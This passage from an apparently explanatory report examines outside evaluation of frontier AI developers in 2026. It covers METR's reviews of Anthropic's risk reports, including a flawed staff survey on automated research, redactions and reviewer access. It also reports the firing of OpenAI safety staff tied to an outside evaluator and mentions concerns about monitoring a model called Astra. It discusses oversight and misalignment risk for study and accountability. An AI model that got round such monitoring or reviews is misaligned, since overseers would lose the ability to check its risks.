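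Safeguards can fail to apply without anyone intending it, and tests of how well a filter works don't cover traffic that never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure in another section of the August report that filters against help with biological weapons did not run on many contractор conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. That period includes February, when Anthropic published its previous set of verdicts.

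### METR's review of the February report

The February report's section on automated research and development (R&D) also concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

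Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and AI research is a good early indicator for other kinds of research. The claim about what Opus 4.6 could not do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it, and so would someone who put it at one in a million, so even unanimous answers of "Unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

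Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR also objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since they might feel some pressure to back down, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

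METR thought the wording might also have influenced people's answers. The survey said it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials with programmers had already raised doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their work.

Two objections were to Anthropic's reasoning and would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic had given no argument that AI research would be automated before, for example, dangerous work in biology. Second, a model that can't fully replace researchers could still speed them up enormously. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

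METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, chiefly its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That is reasonable for Opus 4.6, but a new model has no record of public use on the day of its release, and a model like Model 2, which the public does not use, can never have one.

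As far as METR describes it, Anthropic responded by correcting the record on the survey. METR expected a revised report to make clear that one person had not answered directly, so it removed one significant and one minor issue in an updated version of its review. It kept its other objections and its finding that the evidence was inadequate. METR had also recommended adding an answer option such as "below 1%", asking more people in more neutral words, and tracking measures of research progress that might give earlier warning.

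### Who can check the argument

By August, Anthropic was directly addressing how much AI sped up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of what the company wrote. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

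METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, so "about two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though both are accurate.

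METR also attempted its own measurement, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the unusually deep access it had for an outsider. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index the estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. These ranges are too wide for anyone to say confidently whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2.

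Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, particularly to anyone who fears fast AI progress. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

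The review of the August misalignment section was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. The table compares the terms of METR's three reviews.

| Section reviewed | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
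|---|---|---|---|
| February, automated R&D | A supplementary document and answers to questions | Could redact the review or veto it | None |
| August, misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Could redact the review or veto it | None |
| August, automated R&D | The internal report and extensive company data, with eleven weeks on site | Could redact non-public information | None of the main conclusions, but most of the key evidence in the accompanying assessment |

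METR could publish its first two reviews unredacted, but it had seen less information for them. Anthropic redacted more once METR had wider access. Wider access therefore makes the reviewer's verdict more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily leave the public better informed. A veto is worse than a right to redact, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they won't know to ask about a review that never appears. METR says it wants to move away from vetoes altogether.

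METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows another useful arrangement: METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both can say whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one. This would have been useful in August, when the two versions differed on a figure so close to the threshold.

Evaluators need time as much as they need documents. Apollo Research had three days with Astra before its release, and METR's investigators had six at OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. Longer reviews risk being out of date when they are published. METR began work on the February report on 6 March and published in May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that the report didn't cover. An outside check on a release decision has to come before the release, so evaluators would need standing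 access inside the company before the new model arrives.

Someone also has to request an external review. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had the power to request one for the August report but had not used it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who can tell them where to look. This dependence became a matter of public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

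OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

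Korbak's account does link them. He says OpenAI told him orally that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff did not complete her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra.

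The two sides' statements are partly compatible. A company can dismiss someone for how he shared information with an evaluator and truthfully say that the rule he broke was about confidentiality. Whether the rule was reasonable and whether he broke it depend on what he shared and what OpenAI had authorised, which neither side has published. OpenAI had also invited METR in and let it publish an unflattering account of the incident, which is evidence against the idea that it objected to outside scrutiny as such.

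The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors narrower access, and urged the company to keep its commitment to place outside evaluators within it. The dismissals could affect staff before any policy changes. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell the next evaluator, and the easiest course is to answer only the questions the evaluator asks.
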